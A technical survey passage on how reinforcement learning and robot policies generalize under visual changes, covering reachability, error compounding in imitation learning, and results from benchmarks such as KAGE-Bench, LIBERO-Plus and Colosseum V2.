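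In Procgen the context is a single number, the seed, which the generator uses to set the layout, the artwork and the position of every object. The usual protocol trains a policy on 200 seeds in easy mode or 500 in hard mode and tests it on levels from the full range of seeds. The images from a test level are new by almost any standard, but its seed was as likely to be drawn for training as any other, so the generating distribution has not shifted. The same is true of new levels in CoinRun.

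In some games, policies trained on hard levels needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels, the opposite of the usual pattern in supervised learning. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to an implicit curriculum that a wide range of levels provides.

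Procgen cannot test interpolation and extrapolation separately because its level seeds have no meaningful scale. Level 150 is not "between" levels 100 and 200 in any sense that matters to a player. Kirk and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks combine generated levels with settings that researchers can control.

A score on unseen levels also needs a baseline. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO policies on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with random play on the same levels. In Heist, the policies scored 2.88 on held-out levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the policies' score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not change their held-out score. The policies' gains in Heist were apparently specific to the 200 training levels.

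A policy's score on unseen levels can also depend on how the tester turns its output into an action. On held-out levels of Miner, the same PPO network scored 5.93 when actions were drawn according to its probabilities, but 0.60 when the most probable action was always taken. Random play scored 1.17. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Keshari ran most of the training for only 8 million steps, against the usual 25 million in easy mode, so these scores don't show how well policies can do on Procgen.

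### Training on more of the reachable states

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) applies the idea of reachability to a whole set of training environments. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it in at least one of those environments. No action leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one, so a policy that is optimal in every reachable state will be optimal in any test that starts from a reachable state. It is therefore useful to train even in reachable states that a good policy would never visit in training. The guarantee does not cover tests that start from unreachable states.

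Researchers trained a policy from 40 starting situations in a small grid of four rooms, then tested it on situations that were reachable from those starts and on situations that were not. The reachable tests changed only the player's position and direction. The unreachable tests also moved the doorways to places they had never occupied in training. More exploration during training hardly affected the training score but improved the scores on both sets of tests.

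Exploring one set of rooms can help a policy in another set that it could never have entered. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a player on a cross-shaped board has to reach the centre. Four training tasks start the player at different ends of the cross, each with its own background colour. As long as the player takes the shortest route, the colour predicts the best move perfectly, and PPO policies that had solved all four tasks did not reliably cope with a new colour. If the player also wanders to the other ends of the cross, it has to make every move against every background, and the correlation disappears. Relying on the colour is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the opponent's paddle in Pong, except that here the training environments contain the states that expose it.

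The new colour is unreachable, since no move repaints the board, but whether it is also a distributional shift depends on how the training colours came about. If the environment draws colours at random from a wide palette and has drawn four so far, a fifth colour is just another draw. If the background in training was black by design, a purple one is a shift. The purple image may be identical in both cases. Reachability and shift are therefore separate questions:

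| Test | Could play in training have led there? | Did the same process generate it? |
|---|---|---|
| New start position in a training layout, drawn as in training | Yes | Yes |
| Handover from a stranger | Yes | No, training episodes never start there |
| New Procgen level | No | Yes |
| Amidar with one segment filled | No | No |

The Explore-Go training method starts each episode with a separate policy that explores for a random number of steps and ignores the reward. The main policy then takes over and learns from that point on. This solved the problem of the new colours on the cross-shaped board. On Procgen, whose test levels the paper treats as unreachable, it made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, may have helped in three and may have hurt in two. The exploring policy may not have reached sufficiently different states.

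In a later paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added some random exploratory moves to the experience from which a DQN policy learned in the four-room grid. The policy's score in unreachable tests rose slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate. DQN calculates the value of a move partly from its own estimate for the next state, and after a random move it often has little experience of that state. The error in that estimate then passes back to the earlier state, and the network may use new accidental features of the image to fit the wrong value.

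Explore-Go avoids much of this because the main policy plays on from each new starting point and is trained on what follows. In the four rooms, it scored higher on unreachable tests than a method that never stopped exploring, even though that method tried a larger share of the possible states and actions. Explore-Go also helped the policy reach a green vest in a maze with first-person images. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate the trade-off between variety and accuracy, and that most of their tasks consist of reaching a particular state. Lan and colleagues had already found a similar benefit for off-policy states. When they restarted SAC training episodes from states in the policy's own earlier runs, failures after a handover fell by more than two-thirds in most settings.

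## How a changed image becomes a lost reward

A visual shift doesn't change the environment's rules or rewards, so a repainted background can reduce the reward a policy earns only by changing its actions. To trace how this happens, we need to know how likely the policy is to take each action in each latent state, and how those actions affect the rest of the episode.

### From images to action probabilities

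Suppose the character in the platform game stands in front of an obstacle, and flickering light makes the renderer draw this state brightly 80% of the time and dimly 20% of the time. The policy jumps with probability 0.95 when it receives the bright picture and 0.50 when it receives the dim one, so the overall probability of a jump is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. If a new renderer reverses the proportions, the probability of a jump falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59, even though the state and the policy's response to each picture are unchanged.

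For any renderer O, the same calculation gives

π_O(a|s) = Σₒ π(a|o) × O(o|s)

Cherepanov and colleagues call π_O the induced state policy. They prove that running the image-based policy π with renderer O produces the same distribution of latent states and actions as running π_O in the game directly, with access to the latent state. The expected return J is therefore the same too. For a training renderer O and a changed renderer O′, it follows that

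J(π, O) − J(π, O′) = J(π_O) − J(π_O′)

On the left, one policy plays with two renderers. On the right, two policies play the same unchanged game.

The proof follows a single step of the loop. Given the latent state, the renderer draws an image and the policy picks an action from that image alone. Averaging the policy's action probabilities over the possible images gives π_O. The next latent state depends only on the current one and the action, so we can leave the image out. The same argument applies at every step, so it covers the whole episode. The result therefore also holds for other scores that depend only on latent states and actions, such as the distance covered or whether the character finished the course.

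By the theorem, any loss has to come from the difference between two ways of acting in the same game, so even a change to every pixel is harmless if it leaves the induced state policy unchanged. The theorem does not predict how large the gap will be.

### When the equivalence fails

The proof assumes that the dynamics and rewards are the same under both renderers, and that rewards are bounded and discounted so that the return is finite. It also assumes that the policy has no memory and that the renderer draws each image from the current latent state alone, with fresh randomness at every step.

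The condition on the renderer is easy to violate. Suppose the background is black in half of the episodes and purple in the other half, and the policy acts perfectly on black but makes a fatal error at every step on purple. Half of the episodes then go perfectly. Averaging the action probabilities over the two colours would instead give a policy that errs half the time at every step and almost never finishes. This average is misleading because it treats the colour as a new draw at each step, when the colour stays fixed for the whole episode. Cherepanov and colleagues avoid this mistake by applying the theorem to each visual setting separately and then averaging the returns.

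If the policy has memory, its action no longer depends on the current image alone, so that step of the argument fails. The policy may act differently on two visits to the same latent state, depending on the images that came before. Sometimes we can fix this by including more in the state. If the policy also receives its own last action, we can count that action as part of the state. With frame stacking, we can treat the last few latent states as one state, if the renderer always draws a given latent state the same way.

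This does not work for a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. The memory would have to be part of the state, but its next value depends on the image. A new renderer would then change the dynamics of the enlarged state as well as the action probabilities, so we would no longer be comparing two policies in the same environment.

Feeding past decisions back into a policy can also make a mistake outlast the image that caused it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from recordings of human drivers. A driver who brakes at one moment is usually still braking the next, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. If the car brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and it keeps braking. One frame of glare could be enough to cause the first mistake.

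### The price of a changed action

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that converts differences in actions into a difference in return. It is now known as the performance difference lemma. Let V(s) be the average return from state s onwards if the policy plays with its training images. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if it takes action a first and then continues with its training images. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage of the action. Since the concern here is loss, it is easier to reverse the sign and call V(s) − Q(s, a) the price of the action. The lemma then reads

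J(π_O) − J(π_O′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ × (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))]

where E is the average over episodes played with the changed images. The lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma* give a version for episodes of fixed length without discounting, in which V and Q also depend on the number of steps left.

The loss assigned to an action is calculated as if the images returned to normal immediately afterwards. Suppose a wrong turn takes a robot into a side room, and with its usual images it would be back on course two steps later. That turn is assigned a loss of two steps, even if the changed images will keep the robot in the room for the rest of the episode. The remaining loss is added to the sum later, as the loss assigned to each wrong action inside the room.

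The action at step t loses V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) in expected return, and these losses add up to the total drop in return. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so the average loss at step t is the average of V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁). When we discount these terms and add them over the episode, the value of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves V(s₀), the expected return with training images, minus the average discounted rewards that the policy collected with the changed images.

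The average covers the states that the policy visits after the shift, which are unknown before the test. A tester with a simulator could take states from normal runs, redraw them with the new renderer and calculate how much expected reward each changed action loses. But if those runs never entered the side room, the estimate would include the wrong turn and miss everything that follows it. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. Exchanging the two policies in the lemma would make the average cover the familiar states, but the loss from each action would then depend on how well the policy continues with the changed images, which is also unknown.

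Kakade and Langford's theorem on policy improvement shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose that at each step a new policy acts like the old one with probability 99% and follows some other rule with probability 1%, and that γ = 0.99. Let m be the size of the largest average change in return, positive or negative, from following the other rule for one step in any state and then returning to the old policy. An estimate based on the old policy's states can be at most m in size, but the true loss can exceed it by up to 0.995m. They note that the bound is tight, so even a 1% change in behaviour can make an estimate from the old policy's states badly wrong.

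### Why errors can grow with the square of the episode

The classic result on how errors accumulate comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. It applies here if we treat the policy with its training images as the expert, and the same policy with changed images as an imperfect copy. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copy's decisions affect its later inputs, which can make errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound for tasks that cost between 0 and 1 per step. If the copy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the states that the expert visits, then over T steps

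extra cost ≤ T²ε

A policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps in a task, with an average probability of at most ε per step, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. The expected loss is therefore at most εT² steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 quadruples this bound from 10 to 40.

With an error rate ε of 1% and T = 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the most any policy could lose. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. It attributes the square to the policy never recovering after a mistake.

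Losses this severe occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It makes a mistake 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it uses its own previous output instead, a mistake makes the later outputs wrong until another mistake happens to correct them. Over 100 items, this produces about 29 wrong outputs on average, compared with 1 when the program always receives the correct previous item.

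The growth is linear only if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove that the copy loses at most uTε more reward than the expert if no single mistake loses more than u. The value of u stays small if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. But ε is now the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits, so measuring it again requires a test under the new conditions.

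Spencer and colleagues give a bound equal to the smaller of CuTε and T²ε, where ε is the error rate in the expert's states and C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the copy visits a state to how often the expert does. If the copy reaches a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound, T²ε, applies. This would happen if a robot entered a side room that it never enters in normal runs.

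Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a policy copied from an expert can avoid quadratic growth without further help from the expert. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a single set of parameters for all time steps, and training that maximizes the probability of the expert's recorded actions. It applies to copying in the environment that produced the recordings, so it does not cover a changed camera. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled is stable.

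### One error rate, two outcomes

For example, a robot might have to walk 100 steps down a corridor. It always steps forward when it sees its usual images. When the images are changed, it has a 1% chance of taking a wrong action at each step, independent of the other steps.

Suppose the corridor is a narrow bridge, and any wrong action makes the robot fall off. The robot gets across only if all 100 actions are right, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

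If a wrong action instead moves the robot only one step back, the robot advances by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 steps per action on average, so it needs 100 / 0.98 actions, or about 102. It always reaches the end, but takes about 2% longer.

The performance difference lemma gives the same results. On the bridge, where crossing earns 1, a wrong action loses that reward. The robot has a 0.99ᵗ chance of still being on the bridge after t steps, so the expected loss is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 0.63. In the corridor, a wrong action delays the robot by two steps, one lost and one to make up the ground. The robot makes about 1.02 errors in 102 actions, for a total delay of about 2.04 steps.

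If we used the states from normal runs instead, we would assume that the robot is always still on the bridge. The estimated loss would be 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1, or certain failure, although the robot gets across 37% of the time. For the corridor, the same shortcut gives a delay of 2.00 steps, which is almost right because the robot returns to familiar states after each error.

### The same error in the same place

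Errors caused by a visual shift are rarely independent. If the renderer always draws a given state the same way, and a memoryless policy always responds to a given image the same way, the robot will repeat a wrong action every time it returns to that state.

Suppose a new poster on the corridor wall makes the robot step back at position 60 but nowhere else. On frames from a normal run, it makes one error in 100, so its error rate is still 1%. But when the robot reaches position 60 itself, it steps back to 59, returns to 60, sees the poster and steps back again, so it never reaches the end. Once it is stuck, half of its actions are wrong.

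The errors could also be concentrated in a few episodes. Suppose the corridor has a different wall colour in each of 100 episodes, and the robot is wrong at every step on one colour and right on the other 99.

| Where the 1% of errors fall | If an error is fatal | If an error costs a step back |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% of runs succeed | All runs succeed, in about 102 actions |
| Always at one position | None succeed | None succeed |
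| In every step of one run in 100 | 99% succeed | 99% succeed, in 100 actions |

A policy that draws its actions at random can sometimes escape. If the robot steps forward at position 60 with a probability of 10%, it gets past the poster after an average of nine failed attempts, which add 18 steps. This may help explain why Keshari's policies for Miner scored much better when they drew their actions at random than when they always took the most probable one.

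Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, produced repeated errors of this kind in a simple game. In each episode, the policy sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name its category. A correct answer ends the episode. After a wrong answer, the policy loses a point and tries the same picture again. A DQN policy trained on this game either answered correctly at once or kept repeating the same wrong answer. On new pictures it did worse than two modified versions, one that guessed at random after a miss and one that tried its answers in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

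The test pictures came from the same dataset as the training pictures, so this experiment did not involve a distributional shift, but it does show why training may fail to teach recovery. In training, the picture always determines the answer, so a policy that has learned the answers never needs to guess again. The Amidar policy that mostly stood still on altered boards may have been stuck in a similar way.

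Foster and colleagues bound the loss in a way that accounts for how errors are grouped. The loss is at most the range of possible returns multiplied by the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. For the three rows of the table, that probability is 63%, 100% and 1%. If any error is fatal, these are also the shares of runs that fail. If an error only sets the agent back a step, the bound can be far too high, since every run in the first row then succeeds.

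This probability is the same whether we measure it on the expert's episodes or the copy's, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. A tester can therefore get an upper limit on the loss by redrawing normal runs with a new renderer, without running the policy under the new conditions. In long episodes, though, some harmless disagreement is almost certain, so the limit is of little use.

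### Why scores on single frames predict return poorly

Accuracy on single frames is 99% in every case in the table, yet the success rate ranges from 0% to 100%. We can't predict the success rate from separate frames because they don't show how much reward each error loses, whether errors recur in the same place, or which states the policy reaches afterward.

Another weakness of the average change in action probabilities is that it counts changes that make no difference. Suppose a robot passes 100 pillars and can go round either side of each. A visual shift lowers its probability of going left from 0.9 to 0.5 at every pillar. The average change is 0.4, but the robot loses no reward. Suppose instead that the shift affects only one pillar, where the right side leads off a cliff, and the probability of going left there falls from 1 to 0. The average change is only 0.01, but the robot falls every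 time.

When a policy always takes the action with the highest score, as DQN does, the size of a change in the scores doesn't reliably show whether the decision will change. A tiny change can switch the action if two were nearly tied, while a large one has no effect if the same action still scores highest.

Tests on robots show similar problems even when the images are unchanged. In *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), models with lower average action error tended to succeed less often in a comparison across different amounts of training data. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), validation loss was almost uncorrelated with success at inserting an object (r = 0.08). A few moments can decide such a task, and an average over all frames gives them no extra weight. Cherepanov and colleagues found a comparable pattern under some colour and lighting changes, where policies still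 covered most of the course but rarely finished it.

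## Natural shifts and what they do to trained policies

A natural shift is a change that arises without reference to the policy under test. Dusk falls whether or not a delivery robot can see in poor light, and someone who bumps its camera hasn't worked out which angle would confuse it most. Suppose the new conditions use renderer O with probability D(O). The policy's expected return is then an average over renderers:

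J(π, D) = Σ_O D(O) × J(π, O)

The probabilities D(O) would be the same for any other policy.

For a robot in use, D describes how often each kind of light or camera position occurs. Researchers seldom know those frequencies, so they write a list of changes, decide how strong each one should be, and usually weight them equally. The changes are still natural because nobody designed them to target a particular policy, but the average result reflects performance on the list, which may not resemble the conditions in any real place.

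These lists are often not fully independent of the policies either. For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov and colleagues first tested the visual settings of their platform game on policies trained with PPO. They then picked 34 pairs of training and test conditions, with outcomes ranging from almost no loss to near-total failure, and used PPO again for the main results. The share of severe failures in those results therefore partly reflects which pairs they kept. This is still far from a worst-case perturbation, since they kept some easy pairs on purpose and didn't tune any pair to a particular trained network.

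### Thirty-four changes to one game

Each pair in *KAGE-Bench* differs in a single visual setting, so any loss must come from a change in the induced state policy. For every pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO policies from different seeds for 25 million steps each. They scored each policy at regular intervals under both conditions and recorded its highest score under each. The test scores are optimistic because they come from the checkpoint that did best under the changed images. Someone who had to choose a checkpoint before the images changed would probably get a lower score.

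| What changed | Pairs | Success in training conditions | Success after the change | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

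The training scores are below 1 mainly because some runs apparently never learned the game. Several pairs have a training success of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would produce.

The filters reduced success by 87% but distance by only 12%, partly because the game sets a strict threshold for success. The character has to cover 490 units within 500 time steps, and an ideal run covers about 500, so a policy that is 3% too slow fails every time. When Cherepanov and colleagues removed all colour from the image, the average distance fell from 499 to 436 and success fell from 1.00 to 0.02. These policies could still run and jump, but presumably failed because they hesitated or mistimed a few jumps. Replacing a black background with random noise damaged the basic skill much more, cutting the distance by 73%.

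The rule that always holds down right and jump succeeded 59% of the time, which was better than the trained policies in every row of the table except the last, where they were about level. Under the filters, then, the policies would have finished more often if they had ignored the image, so the altered images must have been provoking wrong actions. But the blind rule's return is far below the −652 that the policies averaged under filters, because each step with the jump button down carries a 10-point penalty.

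### Two results inside one average

No background pair actually had a success rate near 0.42. The average combines two groups of five pairs with very different results.

The policies in the first group trained on a plain black background, and their average success fell from 0.91 to 0.03 when the background became purple, a random choice of three colours, noise or photographs. The policies in the second group trained on several colours or on photographs, and their average success fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. Background would have been the most harmful type of change in the benchmark if Cherepanov and colleagues had included only the first group, and the mildest if they had included only the second.

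The comparison also shows how much varied training can help. On three new background colours (purple, lime and indigo), policies trained on black had a success rate of 0.01, while those trained on red, green and blue reached 0.65. Policies trained on three photographs lost nothing on a new photograph, and those trained on one dropped only from 0.94 to 0.85. Unlike a black background, a single photograph contains many colours and edges, and different parts of it pass behind the character during a run, so a policy has to learn to ignore them.

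The effects of distractors varied just as much. Adding 27 kinds of characters to the scenery left success at 0.80, but adding seven shapes identical to the player's character reduced it from 0.75 to 0.06. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, as with fog.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested several methods meant to make policies robust on eight of the hardest pairs. A version of PPO that covers random rectangles of the training images with colour did better than ordinary PPO on seven of them. Success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven lookalike shapes, and from 0.04 to 0.23 with four moving lights. On the eighth pair, in which the platforms turn from cyan to red, it did much worse than ordinary PPO (0.04 against 0.32). Four other methods never learned the game. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this to the way these methods crop or shift the training images, which destroys the exact screen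 positions that a player needs to time a jump.

Many of the changes are unlike anything a real camera would produce. One filter replaces every hue with its opposite, and another adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 to pixel values that run from 0 to 255. None of the pairs involves moving the camera. Cherepanov and colleagues describe the shifts as stylized and warn against treating the order of the types as a universal ranking.

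### Colours and cameras

An older benchmark did include camera changes and gave almost the opposite order. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) added random changes of colour, camera position and background, each with a severity from 0 to 1, to six standard tasks with simulated bodies, such as walking and balancing a pole. They trained policies on the unaltered versions with SAC and with QT-Opt, a method developed for robot grasping, then tested them on the altered ones.

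All the methods did best with colour changes, worse with camera changes and worst with new backgrounds. The best methods lost half their score at a colour severity of 0.6 or a camera severity of 0.2, but these two scales have no common unit. A colour severity of 0.6 lets each colour channel shift by up to 60% of its range, while a camera severity of 0.2 lets the camera swing by up to 18 degrees and move up to 30% further away. A different camera scale could have reversed the order of colour and camera. The background result is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, since the policies lost half their score when a new background was blended in at less than 10% strength.

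Stone and colleagues then trained and tested policies with all three changes at once, at severities chosen so that the methods of the time could still learn something. If the three effects were independent, the fraction of the score retained under all of them would be the product of the fractions retained under each one. For one version of QT-Opt at the easy level, with the changes varying during each episode, those fractions were 0.84 for camera, 0.93 for colour and 0.83 for background. Their product is 0.65, but the policy retained only 0.33 of its score. Every method they compared in this way retained less than the product, so testing one change at a time can make a policy look safer than it is.

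RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, covers a wider range of tasks, including robot arms, walking robots and driving. The 2026 reanalysis by Wibowo and colleagues shows that its methods respond differently to the same changes. The table gives the share of training success that each method lost on simulated robot-hand tasks. "Mild" and "strong" are the benchmark's easy and hard settings.

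| Method | Colour, mild | Colour, strong | Camera, mild | Camera, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 24% | 30% | 17% | 81% |
| SGQN | 30% | 64% | 18% | 43% |
| SRM | 12% | 45% | 9% | 81% |
| SVEA | 18% | 55% | 18% | 81% |
| VRL3 | 100% | 100% | 32% | 76% |

PIE-G processes images with a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. It loses the least performance under strong colour changes but is among the worst under strong camera changes. SGQN, which trains the policy to focus on the parts of the image that matter for its decisions, shows the reverse pattern. Which of the two does better therefore depends on whether the test changes only the colours or only moves the camera strongly.

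These percentages are approximate. Wibowo and colleagues didn't have each policy's score under training conditions, so they used digitizing software to read training scores off published learning curves and averaged the last 10% of training. In the driving tasks, this gives SVEA a loss of −8% in mildly changed weather, so it scored higher than its estimated training score. A difference of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence, but the difference between 30% and 81% for PIE-G is far too large to come from errors in reading a graph.

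A small relative loss also doesn't make a policy good. In the hardest weather, DrQ lost about 40% of its training return, the smallest loss of the seven methods, but its return was only 38 to begin with and fell to 23. SRM lost 51% but still ended higher, at 45.

### Robots that follow instructions

Much recent work on robots uses vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. But they face the same changes of camera and lighting, and researchers have tested them on a much larger scale.

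In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ten models on altered versions of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They changed the camera, lighting, background textures, image quality, arrangement of objects, wording of the instruction and starting pose of the robot. The first four are visual shifts, while changes to the arrangement of objects and the starting pose are shifts in the initial state. Only one model, RIPT-VLA, was trained with any reinforcement learning; the rest learned from demonstrations.

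The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image quality | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 43.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 36.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 6.6 |

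Moving the camera was the most harmful of the four visual shifts for all ten models. Some of the camera moves were large, though Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. They moved the camera to as much as twice its normal distance, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. In smaller changes, they turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees.

OpenVLA-OFT normally has a second camera on the robot's wrist, and the experimenters moved only the external one. A version without the wrist camera did far worse than the standard one when the external camera moved, but equally well with new backgrounds. The wrist camera also helps with lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with black frames, three of the models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, but they almost never succeeded when both views were black. So some of the apparent robustness to a bad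 external image comes from a second image that the change hardly affects.

RIPT-VLA starts from OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained by imitation, and trains it further by reinforcement learning with a reward for success. Its scores are within three points of OpenVLA-OFT's in every column of the table, so in this case reinforcement learning made almost no difference to robustness.

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or nearly all of the models solved. They rebalanced the rest across types, leaving 10,030 in the final benchmark. As in *KAGE-Bench*, the policies under test had some influence on what the benchmark contains. The effect on OpenVLA-OFT was small, with its success rate for each type of change moving by less than six points, sometimes upwards.

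They also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each combination. They measured interaction with a covariance, which is negative exactly when the fraction of success that remains under both changes is smaller than the product of the fractions that remain under each alone. Stone and colleagues made the same comparison, and here too the fraction that remained under both changes was consistently smaller than the product.

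More varied demonstrations helped most with the changes they covered. Fei and colleagues collected over 20,000 new demonstrations with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, instructions and image quality, then further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate with changed starting poses, which the new demonstrations did not cover, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera result is a fairly weak test of generalization, because the new training views differed from the test views by just 5 degrees.

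### From simulation to a real table

All of these results come from simulators, so it matters whether a simulated change predicts the effect of the corresponding real one. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) checked this for a few cases in *Colosseum V2*, a benchmark with 28 tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 changes to the images, objects or instructions. They tested two policies, ACT and π0.5, both trained purely by imitation from 100 demonstrations per task. ACT, a fairly small network, learned from these demonstrations alone, while π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, had already trained on images and text from the web and on data from other robots.

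Visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29% on average with either one or two arms, and π0.5's by about 8% with one arm and 10% with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5's earlier training and larger image network made it more robust to visual changes. But π0.5 also did worse under normal conditions, succeeding in 21% of attempts with one arm and 13% with two, against 29% and 45% for ACT. Rephrasing the instructions hardly affected ACT, which seems to ignore them, but it lowered π0.5's success rate considerably.

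For the hardware test, Morgan and colleagues trained a new ACT policy on 60 real demonstrations for each of five tasks, and ran it 20 times under each of seven conditions. Simulated success explained only about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). The simulator better predicted how much each change would reduce success. When they divided every success rate by the rate for the same task without changes, the simulated and real figures differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Much of that difference could be chance, since a success rate of 50% measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 points.

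This is encouraging, but it covers one policy and a narrow set of changes. The real tests altered colours, lighting, the size of an object and the instruction. They did not include a moved camera, the visual change that did the most harm in *LIBERO-Plus*.

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot is perhaps the clearest example of a natural shift, because nobody specifies what changes. The images and the physics differ in many small ways at once. *ONE PHASE IS ENOUGH* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) uses this shift to compare two ways of training a robot arm. In distillation, a teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning with direct access to the positions of all the objects, and then a student policy learns to copy the teacher's actions from camera images. The paper's alternative, DRIFT, trains the image-based policy directly by reinforcement learning. Both methods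 used the same amount of computing and the same network, including a fixed image encoder pretrained on natural images.

The simulated tasks were inserting a peg into a hole and pushing a T-shaped block into place. Under training conditions, DRIFT succeeded about 9% more often than distillation. Under shifted conditions, DRIFT's success rate fell by about 14% and distillation's by about 42%, which widened DRIFT's advantage to 61%. These averages include shifts that are not visual. One test moved the image by 24 pixels and another narrowed the camera's field of view. The rest made objects heavier or larger, pushed the robot or the block, or changed the starting positions.

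The gap was similar on the real robot. DRIFT inserted the peg in 67% of 30 trials, compared with 23% for distillation, and pushed the block into place in 77%, compared with 30%. Both methods picked up a cube every time. Marangola and colleagues report the best of three seeds for each method, which they chose using a few real trials, so the figures show what a good run can achieve but not how much runs vary.

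The student practised in situations it had reached itself, with the teacher supplying the right action for each. Its weakness therefore can't come from having seen only the teacher's situations, which is the usual explanation for accumulating errors in imitation. Marangola and colleagues suggest that training directly for success on the task produces more robust behaviour than training to match a teacher. That fits their results but not those of RIPT-VLA, where reinforcement learning made no visible difference. Importantly, RIPT-VLA had already learned its behaviour from demonstrations, whereas DRIFT learned from reward throughout.

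The choice of image encoder mattered at least as much. Marangola and colleagues trained more peg-insertion policies with the same direct method but different fixed encoders. Two of these succeeded in about 73% of simulated attempts, not far below the standard version's 82%. On the real robot, they succeeded in only 10% and 3% of attempts, compared with 67% for the standard version. Reinforcement learning from images therefore does not guarantee robustness by itself, and this failure would have been hard to predict from the simulator scores.

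### Methods built to resist visual change

Specialized methods have improved on ordinary training, but how much depends heavily on the task. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on six tasks with simulated bodies and four with a robot arm. Every policy was trained on clean images and then tested under seven types of visual change, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions.

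Their own method, VIGOR, is for policies that plan ahead with a learned model of how the environment behaves. Such a policy compresses the image into a short list of numbers, then predicts how those numbers will change over the next few steps. A strange image can distort the list, and each prediction builds on the one before, so the error may grow along the plan. During training, VIGOR shifts all the images slightly and overlays half of them with unrelated pictures. It penalizes the model when its predictions from either half differ from what it computes from the images that follow, which are shifted but not overlaid. Both halves are needed, because overlaying pictures on every training image produced only 48% of VIGOR's score on the simulated bodies.

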